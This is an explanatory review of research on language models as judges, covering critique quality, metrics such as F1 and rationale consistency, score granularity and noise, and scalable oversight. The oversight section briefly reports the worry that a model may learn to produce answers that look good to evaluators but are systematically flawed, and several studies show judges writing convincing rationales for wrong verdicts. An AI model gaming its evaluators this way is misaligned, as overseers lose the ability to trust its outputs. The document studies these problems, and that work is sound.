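# Can language models critique other models' answers, and does training on critiques make them finer graders?

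## Judges, critiques and fine-grained scores

Most of what a large language model writes has no answer key, so someone has to read a summary or a piece of advice to judge whether it is good. Because this is slow and expensive, developers began to give the job to a second language model. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) called this practice "LLM-as-a-judge" and compared it with human voting. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

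A judge is a language model that evaluates another model's output. Judges were first used to rank finished models. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, list two newer uses: supplying the reward while another model trains, and checking candidate answers when a model is in use. A judge's faults could already distort rankings, but when the judge supplies the reward, the model being trained can learn them too.

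### One judgment from start to finish

A user asks a chatbot to expand a line of Chinese verse, "withered vines, old trees, and crows at dusk", into a paragraph that conveys loneliness. The chatbot describes a solitary walker on a desolate path, with hoarse crows overhead and loneliness surging like a tide. In the last lines the narrator turns cheerful, claiming not to fear loneliness because it teaches independence and strength. A judge then receives the question and the answer, with instructions to comment on five qualities (correctness, user satisfaction, coherence, creativity, richness) and give an overall score out of ten.

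In *CritiqueLLM*, Ke, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave this example paragraph to three judges. ChatGPT praised everything and gave it 8, explaining that it had taken points off because the paragraph's factual accuracy could not be checked. It suggested adding more facts. GPT-4 gave it 9, found no significant deficiency and recommended fresher metaphors. A smaller model that Ke and colleagues had trained for judging gave it 7 and pointed out that the ending was too positive for the mood the user had asked for. A human grader had given the paragraph 3 out of 5.

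Each of these judgments has a written critique of what is right or wrong with the answer and why, and a countable verdict, which is a score, a preference or a pass/fail label. A critique is informative if it names real faults or merits specific enough for a reader to tell the answer from a slightly better or worse one. The remark about the ending is informative in this sense. The call for fresher metaphors is too general, since it applies to almost any descriptive prose, and the call for more facts hardly suits a mood piece. Ke and colleagues chose the example to show their own judge to advantage, and a single example can't establish how GPT-4 usually behaves.

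### Ways of asking for a verdict

Pointwise grading means scoring one answer by itself. The prompt can be very simple. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a template in which the judge writes its reasoning and then gives one score from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity.

In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which two models were asked to explain how the Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life. The first answer gave three nearly identical sentences about the money supply, while the second discussed interest rates, inflation and employment. In its critique, GPT-4 described the first answer as repetitive and short of clear examples, and it chose the second.

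Comparing every pair of answers takes 45 comparisons for ten answers and 4,950 for a hundred. Pairwise verdicts can also depend on the order of the answers. When Zheng and colleagues showed judges pairs of very similar answers and then swapped the order, GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%. To correct for this, they suggested asking twice and counting a win only if the same answer won in both positions. Pointwise grading avoids both problems, but they warned that it may miss subtle differences between two answers and that absolute scores tend to drift when the judge model changes. Some tasks still require pointwise grading. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a test of judges on student mathematics, requires a judge to score one solution at a time, and partial credit depends on details such as a missing intermediate step.

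A judge's granularity is the smallest difference in quality that its scores can reliably show. Random noise is one limit on it. In Ye and Benton (2026), *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Claude Opus 4.1 graded the same short stories repeatedly on a 100-point scale, and its scores for the same story had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, a single reading of each of two stories whose true scores differ by three points will put them in the wrong order about one time in three. Averaging sixteen readings of each reduces that to about three times in a hundred. But averaging doesn't help a judge that never notices what makes one story better, which is the limit at issue here.

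A judge can also use a reference, which is a trusted answer shown alongside the one it grades. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt, in 6 when told to reason step by step, and in 3 when given a reference. GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately, but the wrong answers misled it. References help outside mathematics too: *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports gains in both pairwise and pointwise judging. But this method requires a good answer to exist already. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) ran no reference-based test on one of its datasets because it lacked suitable reference answers. Judging without a reference is harder, and work that nobody has done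 before normally has to be judged that way.

A general judge, a model given a prompt but no training for the task, can do all of this. To make a fine-tuned judge, developers train an existing model further on examples of evaluation, adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Singh and colleagues describe the usual method, which starts with questions, answers and verdicts known to be right. A stronger "teacher" model writes judgments, and the developers sort these by whether the verdict matches the known one. In supervised fine-tuning, the new judge learns to imitate the matching judgments; in direct preference optimisation, it learns to favour a matching judgment over one that doesn't match. Reinforcement learning uses no teacher and rewards the judge for reaching right verdicts itself. The appeal is a small, cheap judge that performs like a large one and is less easily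 swayed by length or position. However, the sorting step checks only verdicts, so a judgment with a right verdict and an empty critique still goes into the training set.

### Measuring agreement with people

Researchers check a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of people or another trusted source. For preferences, the natural measure is accuracy, the share of pairs on which the judge and the person agree. For scores, it is a correlation, which runs from 1 (perfect agreement) through 0 (no tendency either way) to −1 (perfect opposition).

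Pearson correlation measures how closely the judge's scores rise and fall in proportion to the person's. For each answer, it subtracts the person's average from the person's score and the judge's average from the judge's score, then multiplies the two differences. It adds up these products and divides by a number reflecting how widely both sets of scores spread. Rank correlation uses only the order of the scores. Spearman's version replaces each score with its rank and then applies Pearson's calculation. Kendall's version subtracts the number of answer pairs the judge puts in the wrong order from the number it puts in the right order, then divides by the total number of pairs; a common variant adjusts for ties.

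Five answers with invented scores show how far the measures can diverge.

| | Person | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Answer B | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| Answer C | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Answer D | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Answer E | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Pearson with person | | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Spearman with person | | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Kendall with person | | −0.20 | 1.00 |

Judge X ranks the four good answers in exactly reverse order, yet its Pearson correlation is still 0.80. Both sets of scores average 7, and multiplying each answer's two distances from that average gives 36, 0, 2, 2 and 0, which add up to 40. Dividing by the spread, 50, gives 0.80. Answer A, which is obviously bad, contributes 36 of the 40. Judge Y scores answer A far too high but ranks all five answers correctly. A judge that gave every answer an 8 would have an undefined correlation, because its scores have no spread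 and the formula would divide by zero.

The level at which researchers compute the correlation matters just as much. At text level, Ke and colleagues correlate the scores of different models' answers to one question, then average over the questions. At system level, they first average each model's scores over all questions, then correlate the averages. Errors on single answers tend to cancel in the averages, so a judge can rank eight models almost perfectly and still be poor at telling which of two answers is better.

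None of these figures measures the quality of the written critique. Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026), in *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, complain that researchers seldom examine judges' evaluations beyond comparing them with human labels. Evaluating the judge (meta-evaluation) should also include measuring what share of a critique's points are right (precision) and what share of the answer's real faults it finds (recall).

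### Scalable oversight

Model judges and critiques matter for supervising AI as well as for making grading cheaper. Much of chatbots' behaviour comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards the kind they rate highly. The method works because evaluating an output is usually faster and easier than producing an ideal one, as McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) explain in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They expected that even experienced experts would soon be unable to evaluate outputs reliably. Scalable oversight is the search for ways of supervising AI that would still work after that point. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define it as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires, and they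 count critiques as one form of supervision, alongside labels and reward signals. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives their definition alongside an older one, which mentions only making good use of limited human attention. Ye and Benton similarly distinguish work that is too difficult for any person to check from work that people could check if there were less of it. A judge might replace the expert where the problem is volume, but would have to help the expert evaluate the work where the problem is difficulty.

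Critiques looked promising for that second job because checking an objection is often easier than finding it. In one example from McAleese and colleagues, a short program had to open files only inside a directory called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code tested whether the file's path started with that name. The critique pointed out that a directory with a similar name would also pass the test. A programmer might well overlook this flaw but can confirm it in a minute once told. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, also worried that if evaluators do not look closely, a model may learn to produce answers that look good to them but are systematically flawed. They trained models to critique summaries. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique said it should have mentioned that the setting was a video game, Minecraft.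 People given such critiques found about 50% more flaws than people without them.

Early studies found two problems with model critiques. McAleese and colleagues' critic models reported bugs that did not exist, which could lead a person to make a new mistake. Saunders and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger models' critiques were catching up with their ability to tell whether an answer was flawed, so a model may detect a flaw but fail to describe it. As of October 2026, no leading AI company had been documented using scalable-oversight protocols in production, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*.

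### The claim under examination

Most people who built a dedicated judge prompted GPT-4 directly for evaluations and trained a smaller model on its output. Ke and colleagues observed that the critiques these judges write are seldom informative, whether the judge scores one answer or compares two, and particularly when it has no reference answer to consult. They wrote that the critiques therefore "cannot provide fine-grained distinguishability on generated texts", which makes the evaluations worse.

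"These models" refers to the trained judges, not to all strong models, GPT-4 included. Ke and colleagues recommended their own judge, which was trained on critiques first written with a reference in view, by reporting that it performed comparably to GPT-4 on one measure. This suggests they did not consider GPT-4 a hopeless critic. The claim may also be true of strong models in general, but that needs separate evidence.

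Even in its narrow form, the claim combines three questions that need different evidence. Testing whether the critiques are informative requires comparing them with the actual errors in the answers, and repeating the comparison for the general judges of 2025 and 2026. Testing whether training on better critiques makes scores finer requires isolating the cause, since a judge may improve because the critiques taught it what to look for, or merely because it saw more examples or cleaner verdicts. Whether human oversight can rely on such a judge is harder to answer than either, because a judge that separates close answers today will later have to grade a stronger model's answers to questions for which nobody has a reference answer.

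## Testing whether a general judge's critiques are informative

A verdict is easy to check against a trusted one. Critiques are harder to check because two good reviewers may raise different points about the same answer, and nobody can list every fair point in advance. Researchers have asked experts to grade critiques one at a time, compared critiques with faults that people had already listed or planted, counted the true and false claims in them, and given them to a model to see whether its revised answer improves.

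### Experts mark each critique

In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) had experts mark critiques of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps. The tasks came from τ-bench, a benchmark in which the agent serves a retailer's customers, and DA-Code, in which it writes programs to clean and analyse data. The agents were two open-weight models, OpenAI's small GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's larger Qwen3-235B. Only Qwen3 attempted the DA-Code tasks.

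The judges were also open-weight models, guided only by a prompt. GPT-OSS-120B judged everything twice, once at low reasoning effort and once at high, and Qwen3-235B judged without a separate reasoning phase. For each step, the judge read only the record up to that point, wrote a short critique and said whether the step contained an error. In one critique, the judge objected that the agent had looked up a placeholder order number instead of the corrected one the customer had provided.

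Three data scientists, each with more than ten years' experience, then read the full records and labelled every critique of a flagged step. They labelled a critique "spot on" if the step contained an error and the critique explained it correctly, "poor reasoning but correct location" if the step contained an error but the critique explained it badly, and "should not have flagged" if the step had no error. All three labelled the first 15 records, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. After that, a single annotator labelled each record, which took 20 to 30 minutes. In total, they labelled 1,131 critiques.

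| Judge | Spot on | Right place, poor reasoning | Should not have flagged | All critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 250 (58%) | 112 (26%) | 68 (16%) | 430 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 157 (35%) | 109 (24%) | 187 (41%) | 453 |
| Qwen3-235B | 148 (60%) | 68 (27%) | 32 (13%) | 248 |

At high effort, GPT-OSS-120B pointed to a real error in 84% of its critiques and explained it correctly in 58%. The abstract of *Counsel* gives higher figures for the strongest judge, about 88% for location and 65% for reasoning, but none of the three judges reaches either figure when the counts from both benchmarks are pooled. On the pooled figures, someone debugging an agent could usually trust the judge about where to look, but would often have to work out the cause themselves.

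High effort reduced false alarms from 187 to 68. Pisupati and colleagues write that it also reduced poor reasoning, but the number of critiques with poor reasoning went from 109 to 112. High effort did help the explanations indirectly, because more of the critiques concerned real errors. Among those, the share that explained the error correctly rose from 59% at low effort to 69% at high effort.

These percentages all measure precision. The annotators checked only the errors a judge had flagged, since looking for missed ones would have meant redoing the whole evaluation by hand, so the number of errors that every judge missed is unknown. The table still allows a comparison between judges because they read the same records. Qwen3 looks like the most careful of the three, with the fewest false alarms and the highest share of spot-on critiques, but a judge can get high precision by flagging only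 obvious errors. GPT-OSS-120B at high effort correctly explained 250 errors, compared with Qwen3's 148.

Two features of the set-up probably affect the number of false alarms. The annotators, unlike the judges, knew how each task had turned out, so a few of the objections may have been reasonable when the judge made them. The judges also had instructions to report any error, including a step that was merely inefficient. A more lenient prompt might have produced fewer false alarms but more missed errors.

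### Comparing critiques with faults that are already known

Measuring recall requires a list of faults compiled without the judge's help. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made such lists from HelpSteer3, a collection of paired answers whose human reviewers explained in writing why they preferred one to the other. GPT-5 broke each explanation into separate, concrete points and dropped vague ones such as "overall poor". The resulting test, HelpSteer3-Atomic, contains 1,000 pairs of answers with three to seven points each, divided equally among code, science and mathematics, general conversation, and languages other than English.

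The judge must give five reasons, the most important first, before choosing an answer. A second model compares these reasons with the human reviewers' points and scores each match between 0 and 1. Each reason can match only one point, so a sweeping remark can't earn credit several times. Adding up the scores for a pair of answers and dividing by the number of reviewers' points gives the share of those points that the judge recovered. Wang and colleagues call the average of this share over all pairs "rationale consistency".

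In one pair, the user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with the message "play your game in advance to relieve stress" and a limit of 100 characters. The reviewers preferred answer B and made four points: A never named the product, used hashtags and ran over the limit, while B left out the idea of playing in advance. Two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini, also chose B, so scoring only their verdicts would have rated them equally. In its critique, o3 recovered three of the four points by counting the characters and noticing both the missing name and what B had left out. o3-mini recovered none. It praised B for its emoji, its clear labels and a heading that said the advertisements were under 100 characters, but it hadn't checked whether they were.

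The two models differed in this way over the whole test. Their verdicts were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models Wang and colleagues tested recovered only about 40% of the reviewers' reasons.

The judge did better than that figure suggests, because the reviewers didn't write down every fault and a judge gets no credit for a real one they left out. If they made seven points, a judge limited to five reasons can't score above 0.71. A second expert might also miss many of the first one's points, so the fair ceiling is probably below 1. The comparisons between models are more trustworthy than the absolute scores, since every model was scored against the same lists, and replacing the model that did the matching hardly changed the scores.

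Wang and colleagues also found that rewarding a judge only for correct verdicts can make its reasons worse. Such training lowered one model's rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21, whereas training in which the reward also depended on the model's reasons raised it to 0.37.

#### Planted errors

Another way to get a complete list of an answer's faults is to insert them deliberately. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) took questions with known answers from medicine, law, mathematics, science, logic and general knowledge. GPT-4o expanded most of the right answers into short explanations and wrote a rival version of each with exactly one error. The error might be an invented fact, a reversed logical relation, a qualified statement made absolute, or the omission of a necessary limit, such as the patients for whom a drug is unsafe. Seven general judges chose between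 the two versions of 2,092 answers and gave their reasons in a few sentences.

For each judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read 100 rationales from cases where the judge had chosen correctly, and decided whether each one named the planted error. It accepted 622 of the 700, or 89%. A person who reviewed 120 of these decisions disagreed with ten, in each case because Sonnet 4.6 had been too strict. The reviewer could see the model's decision beforehand, which may have encouraged agreement, but nothing suggests that 89% is too high.

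Part of the gap between 89% and 0.4 comes from the difference in tasks. When two versions of an answer differ in only one place, comparing them almost reveals where the error is. HelpSteer3's reviewers compared answers with several unrelated faults, which is closer to what a judge usually handles.

On the 245 pairs that at least one judge had got wrong, the share of rationales accepted ranged from 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The ranking means little because the samples were so small that Flash's true rate could be anywhere from 11% to 78%. Scoring rationales only when the verdict is right can also make a judge look better than it is. GPT-4o-mini's rationales were accepted 75% of the time, but it chose correctly so rarely on these pairs that it got both the verdict and the reason right in only about 20% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got both right in 77%.

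Even the strongest judge struggled with omissions. On the difficult pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the better answer in 92% of cases with an invented fact but only 59% of those with an omission, where chance is 50%. Li and colleagues also built a separate difficult set without looking at the judges' mistakes, and there it scored 37% on omissions, though on only 30 pairs. In this set, the flawed answers also contained extra correct statements and the good answers had a small blemish, so judges may have rewarded the additional material. Still, it makes sense that omissions are harder to catch than invented facts such as a fake drug trial, because a reader can notice a missing warning only if they already know it belongs there.

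#### A critique can support its verdict and still be wrong

Li and colleagues checked explanations only when the verdict was right. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) also checked them when the verdict was wrong. Its benchmark has 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. A person compared each pair on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. For each of these, they chose the better answer or declared a tie, and wrote a reason. Twelve judges then did the same.

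The team showed annotators 390 of the judges' rationales, without the question or either answer, and asked which answer each rationale favoured. When a judge's verdict was wrong, the annotators inferred that wrong verdict from 87% of the rationales and the correct one from only 2%. The rationales for wrong verdicts were therefore clear and consistent with those verdicts, so a reader who saw only the judge's output would have had little reason to suspect an error.

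Wang and colleagues give an example of this. A user insisted that a "Geoffrey Hurd" had admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. One answer suggested that Geoffrey Howe, one of her ministers, might have called himself "mesmerized" by her, then explained how metaphors differ from literal claims. The other answer said that no source supported the story. The human reviewers objected that the first answer had no evidence for the remark and wandered off the subject. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, preferred the first answer and gave a critique fully consistent with that verdict, praising the speculation and defending the digression. GPT-5's critique made all the reviewers' objections.

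The same judge writes both the critique and the verdict, so if it misreads the answer, both can contain the same mistake. Checking whether they agree will catch inconsistencies, but catching a shared mistake requires checking the critique against the answer itself or an independent account of the answer's faults.

*PRIMEAPE* counts a verdict as wrong if it differs from the choice of one annotator, whose work a colleague then reviewed. In 9% of the comparisons, the five best judges all agreed on a verdict that differed from the annotator's, and in more than half of those the annotator had called a tie. The judges may share a reluctance to call ties, which were common in this data, but some of these cases could also be human mistakes. Rationales for wrong verdicts covered 21–23% of the human reasoning, compared with 36–39% for right ones, according to an automatic measure of overlap. Mikhailov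 and colleagues did not check that measure against human judgment, so it deserves less weight than the 87%.

They also tested whether asking for a rationale improves the verdict, as it might if writing one helps the judge reason. They measured agreement by macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on "A", "B" and "tie" and averages the three, so that a judge can't do well by always giving the most common label. When one prompt covered all five criteria, asking for rationales raised the average by 1.4 points. Most of that gain came from the three weakest judges, which had often failed to give a readable verdict and failed less often when asked for a rationale. Six of the other nine judges got worse. When each criterion had its own prompt, asking for rationales lowered the average by 1.5 points. A written critique may be useful in itself, but these results give no general reason to expect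 it to make the verdict more accurate.

### Counting the claims in a critique

Experts lose information when they mark a whole critique as good or bad, because it may contain two sound objections and an invented one. *The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes MetaCritique, a method that splits a critique into the smallest statements that still make sense alone. It then calculates precision and recall from these statements, using a reference critique as the list of points that the tested critique should mention or imply. It combines the two into an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum.

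Suppose experts list four faults in an answer, and a judge's critique makes five points. Three of the points match different faults on the list, and the other two are mistaken. Precision is 3/5, or 0.60, and recall is 3/4, or 0.75. F1 is then 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or about 0.67. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a judge can't score well by making one safe remark or by objecting to everything.

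A judge can still score fairly well by padding its critiques. If it adds five true but trivial remarks to the same critique, about the answer's length or politeness, precision rises to 8/10 and F1 to 0.77, although the reader learns nothing more about the faults. Counting also gives a misplaced comma the same weight as a fatal dose. A fairer count would leave out remarks that don't bear on the answer's quality and give serious faults more weight, but someone would then have to decide which faults are serious.

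Expert lists are expensive, so Sun and colleagues had GPT-4 write the reference answer and the reference critique, extract the statements and judge each one. They tried this on 100 flawed answers to tasks such as question answering and summarisation. GPT-4 agreed with the human annotators on 85–89% of single statements, about as often as another person did. For critiques written by models, the F1 scores correlated at 0.89 with scores the annotators produced by the same steps. When GPT-4 instead rated each critique directly from 1 to 7, the correlation was 0.39. Models seem to grade critiques much more reliably when the job is broken into small questions.

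But the annotators also worked from GPT-4's reference critiques, so their agreement with GPT-4 doesn't show that these references were complete. The critics' scores give some reason for doubt. GPT-3.5 got an F1 of 69 out of 100 and human critics got 64, even though the humans' statements were true slightly more often (83% against 81%). The humans wrote about three statements per critique, while GPT-4's references averaged seven. The humans may have missed things, but it is at least as likely that they mentioned only what mattered and lost marks for leaving out other points that GPT-4 included.

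Sun and colleagues themselves warn that recall is a poor measure for creative work. Two editors can give a short story entirely different and equally good advice, and no reference critique could contain all of it. This limitation matters because developers need judges most for such work.

### Using the critique to revise the answer

A critique that names real faults should help someone fix them. Sun and colleagues found some support for this when GPT-4 used critiques to revise answers, since critiques with higher F1 tended to produce better revisions. We can therefore also test a critique by how good the revised answer is, and on tasks with definite answers this doesn't require a list of faults.

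*RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) judges a critique mainly by the correction it leads to. The paper describes CriticEval, a 2024 benchmark, as an earlier attempt that scored a model's critiques and corrections separately, so the correction did not affect the critique's score. It also examines CriticBench, another 2024 benchmark, which counted a critique as good whenever its verdict on the answer was right. Human evaluators found that 26% of all CriticBench's critiques had a right verdict but were of low quality, and another 15% had a wrong verdict but were of high quality. So 68% of the critiques with right verdicts were of high quality, compared with 78% of those with wrong verdicts. That difference may be due to chance, but the verdicts were clearly no guide to the quality of these critiques.

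In *RealCritic*, a model receives a problem and a proposed solution, writes a critique and then writes a corrected solution. The critique counts as good if the corrected answer is right. The problems come from eight sets, five in mathematics and three of multiple-choice questions, mostly in science. When a model criticises other models' solutions, about half of the solutions are already right, so a critic that changed nothing would score about 50%, which Tang and colleagues use as the baseline. All six models beat it on average. GPT-4o scored 55.1% and OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-mini scored 65.6%.

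A more demanding comparison is with the same model solving the same problems alone.

| Average % correct | Solving alone | After criticising its own solution | After criticising another model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 56.0 | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| Mistral Large | 58.9 | 57.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6 | 62.5 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0 | 61.0 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6 | 54.1 | 55.1 |
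| o1-mini | 59.3 | 62.6 | 65.6 |

Four of the six models did worse after criticising another model's solutions than when they solved the problems alone. GPT-4o solved 95% of the grade-school mathematics problems alone, but only 85% after criticising another model's attempts. Reading a flawed solution seems to have misled it more often than criticising the solution helped. Five of the six models also did worse after criticising their own solutions.

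Only o1-mini gained in both columns. Most of its improvement after self-criticism came from two sets where its first answers were surprisingly poor, though weaker models did well. It first scored 20% on college mathematics, where the weaker models scored at least 40%, and 68% on a set of school science questions, where they scored at least 87%. On these sets, it may have been fixing something like the format of its answers instead of finding errors in its reasoning.

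The critic and the corrector are the same model, so a model that can solve the problem can write an empty critique and still produce the right answer. Tang and colleagues adjusted the prompt and added a check to discourage this, but a strong solver will still tend to look like a strong critic. A sound critique can also get no credit because the correction contains a mistake.

*Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark, JETTS, in which a judge criticises an answer, a different model revises it, and the cycle runs up to nine times before the judge picks the best version. The paper compares the result with two methods that use less computing. One takes the model's single most probable answer, and the other generates ten answers and lets the judge choose. A score of 1.0 means that revision did as well as the better of these methods. The six judges that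 could take part scored from 0.94 to 0.996, so revising with their critiques took more computing and, on average, gave worse results.

The JETTS result is discouraging, but it is weak evidence about general judges, because the ten judges tested were mostly models with 7 to 70 billion parameters that developers had trained specially for judging. It does show that training a model to judge doesn't automatically make its critiques useful. The result also depends on the revising model, which may be unable to act on good advice.

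*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes how a poor critique causes harm in a working system. A judge rejects weak explanations of why a user might like a recommended item, and its reason for each rejection becomes the instruction for rewriting the explanation. If the judge correctly rejects an explanation but gives the wrong reason, the writing model tries to fix the wrong problem. The developers therefore compare the judge's reasons with the reasons humans give, even when both reject the same explanation. They also found that their weakest writing model stayed well behind the others no matter how many times the judge sent its work back.

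### How the answer depends on the model, the task and the date

The better general judges of 2025 often name real faults, so Ke and colleagues' complaint about uninformative critiques would be too sweeping for the judges of that year. But even these judges miss many of the faults that people consider important, and models whose verdicts are about equally accurate differ a great deal in how many they miss. In HelpSteer3-Atomic, Gemini 3 Pro recovered substantially more of the reviewers' reasons than Gemini 3 Flash, though the two chose the better answer about equally often. A developer who picks the cheaper judge because its verdicts are just as good may be getting much worse critiques without knowing it. Reasoning effort also affects the critiques, and papers don't always report that setting.

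The quality of a judge's critiques can depend as much on the task as on the model. In *Counsel*, Qwen3's critiques were spot on 63% of the time for customer service but 43% for data analysis, while GPT-OSS-120B at high effort managed about 60% on both. In *RealCritic*, GPT-4o's corrections raised the share of other models' solutions that were right from 50% to 85% in grade-school mathematics. On a set of graduate-level science questions, they lowered it from 50% to 31%, so GPT-4o spoiled far more right answers than it repaired wrong ones. Its critiques did harm on the questions where a non-specialist would have the most trouble noticing it. The best judge can also change with the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first among the judges that Wang and colleagues tried on 207 pairs of creative texts, but it didn't lead on HelpSteer3-Atomic.

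Newer reasoning models such as o3 and GPT-5 recover more of the human reasons than GPT-4.1 or Claude 3.5, which suggests that critiques have been improving. But the scores from 2024, 2025 and 2026 can't be joined into a trend, because they measure different things on different answers. The tested models are also older than those available when the papers were written. Mikhailov and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol to help with the text and code of their November 2026 paper, but the judges they tested included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all from 2025. Li and colleagues, writing in October 2026, tested models of the same age or older. A current model would probably do better on most of these measures, but we can't tell from its predecessors' results whether it would notice a missing warning or recover much more than 0.4 of what human reviewers saw.

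## Measuring how finely a judge can grade

A judge that finds the real faults in an answer still has to turn them into a score, and it can lose detail at that step. Two answers with quite different critiques may both get 8 out of 10. How finely a judge grades therefore depends on the scores it gives, and the number of points on its scale is a poor guide.

### How many grades a judge really uses

Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three judges score the same 15,406 answers on several scales. On the 0-to-100 scale, each judge used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible scores, and 75% to nearly 100% of its scores were multiples of five.

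Even the number of distinct scores overstates how finely a judge grades, because a score used twice counts as much as one used thousands of times. A better measure starts from the tie probability, the chance that two answers picked at random have the same score. This is the sum of the squared shares of answers at each score. Dividing 1 by it gives the number of equally used grades that would produce as many ties. If a judge gives 40% of answers a 7, another 40% an 8 and the remaining 20% a 9, the tie probability is 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.36. Since 1/0.36 is about 2.8, the judge's ten-point scale is equivalent to fewer than three equally used grades. By this measure, Gondara and colleagues' 0–100 scale was equivalent to 7 to 10 grades and their five-point scale to 3 to 4.

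Those judges answered with reasoning switched off, and a judge that reasons first might spread its scores more widely. But a judge that picked scores at random would use all 101 of them and have no granularity, so the spread has to be checked against people's opinions of the same answers.

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports a check of this kind with 12 judges and 5,000 questions, each with one answer that GPT-4 had preferred and one it had rejected. The judges scored each answer on its own. Most scores fell near the top of the scale, and some judges gave even the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8 out of 10.

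Girrbach and colleagues measured agreement in two ways. The strict count required the preferred answer to score higher, while the lenient count also accepted ties, so the difference between the two is the share of ties. On a five-point scale, Meta's Llama 3 70B, one of the better judges, reached 50.1% on the strict count and 92.6% on the lenient one, which means it tied 42.5% of the pairs and put 7.4% in the wrong order. On a ten-point scale, its ties fell to 27.1%, while correct orderings rose by 11.1 percentage points and wrong ones by 4.3. Guessing would have split the former ties evenly, so the extra grades carried information, but more than a quarter of the new distinctions were wrong.

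Judges also tend to avoid extreme scores. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, a 2026 paper on essay marking, measures this by the slope of a regression line. When the human score for an essay rose by one point, the judges' scores rose by only 0.29 to 0.44 points on average. The slope between two human raters was 0.50, and even that comparison favors the judges, because they were measured against a less noisy label based on both raters. This compression doesn't change the order of the answers, so a rank correlation can't detect it. But once a judge rounds its compressed scores to whole grades, answers that people would grade differently end up tied.

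Compressing scores into a narrow range would do the most harm when only the extremes matter, such as when a funder is looking for the few best papers. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* (Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang, 2025) describes a project in which GPT-5 Pro rates 59 papers that human experts have already evaluated, using the same criteria as the experts. The ratings are percentiles with a range of uncertainty. Percentiles make compression easy to see, because a judge that places almost every paper between the 60th and 80th percentiles must be wrong about many of them if the papers are a fair sample of the field.

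The range of numbers a judge can choose from also affects its scores. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) varied the scale's width, starting point and step size, and found that narrow or shifted ranges often changed the scores most. Stronger and larger judges were generally less affected.

### How much of a score is chance

A judge can use many different grades and still fail to give the same answer the same grade each time. Girrbach and colleagues had each judge score every answer ten times. The most consistent judges gave an answer their most common grade for it in 70–80% of the runs, and the least consistent did so in 40–50%.

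Whether that is a problem depends on how different the answers are. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge*, took 29 pairs of good answers and had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, score each answer 50 times. The average scores of the two answers in a pair typically differed by 0.19 points out of ten for one judge and 0.36 for the other. If a judge gives whole-number grades, any change from one run to the next is at least one point, which is roughly three to five times as large as these gaps.

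When the same judges compared the two answers directly, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict for that pair. Verdicts on most pairs were fairly stable, but for about a quarter of pairs, more than one in five differed from the majority. Some of this variation came from the order of the answers, which changed between runs, because GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer. On average, it took 11 runs for a majority vote to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50 runs.

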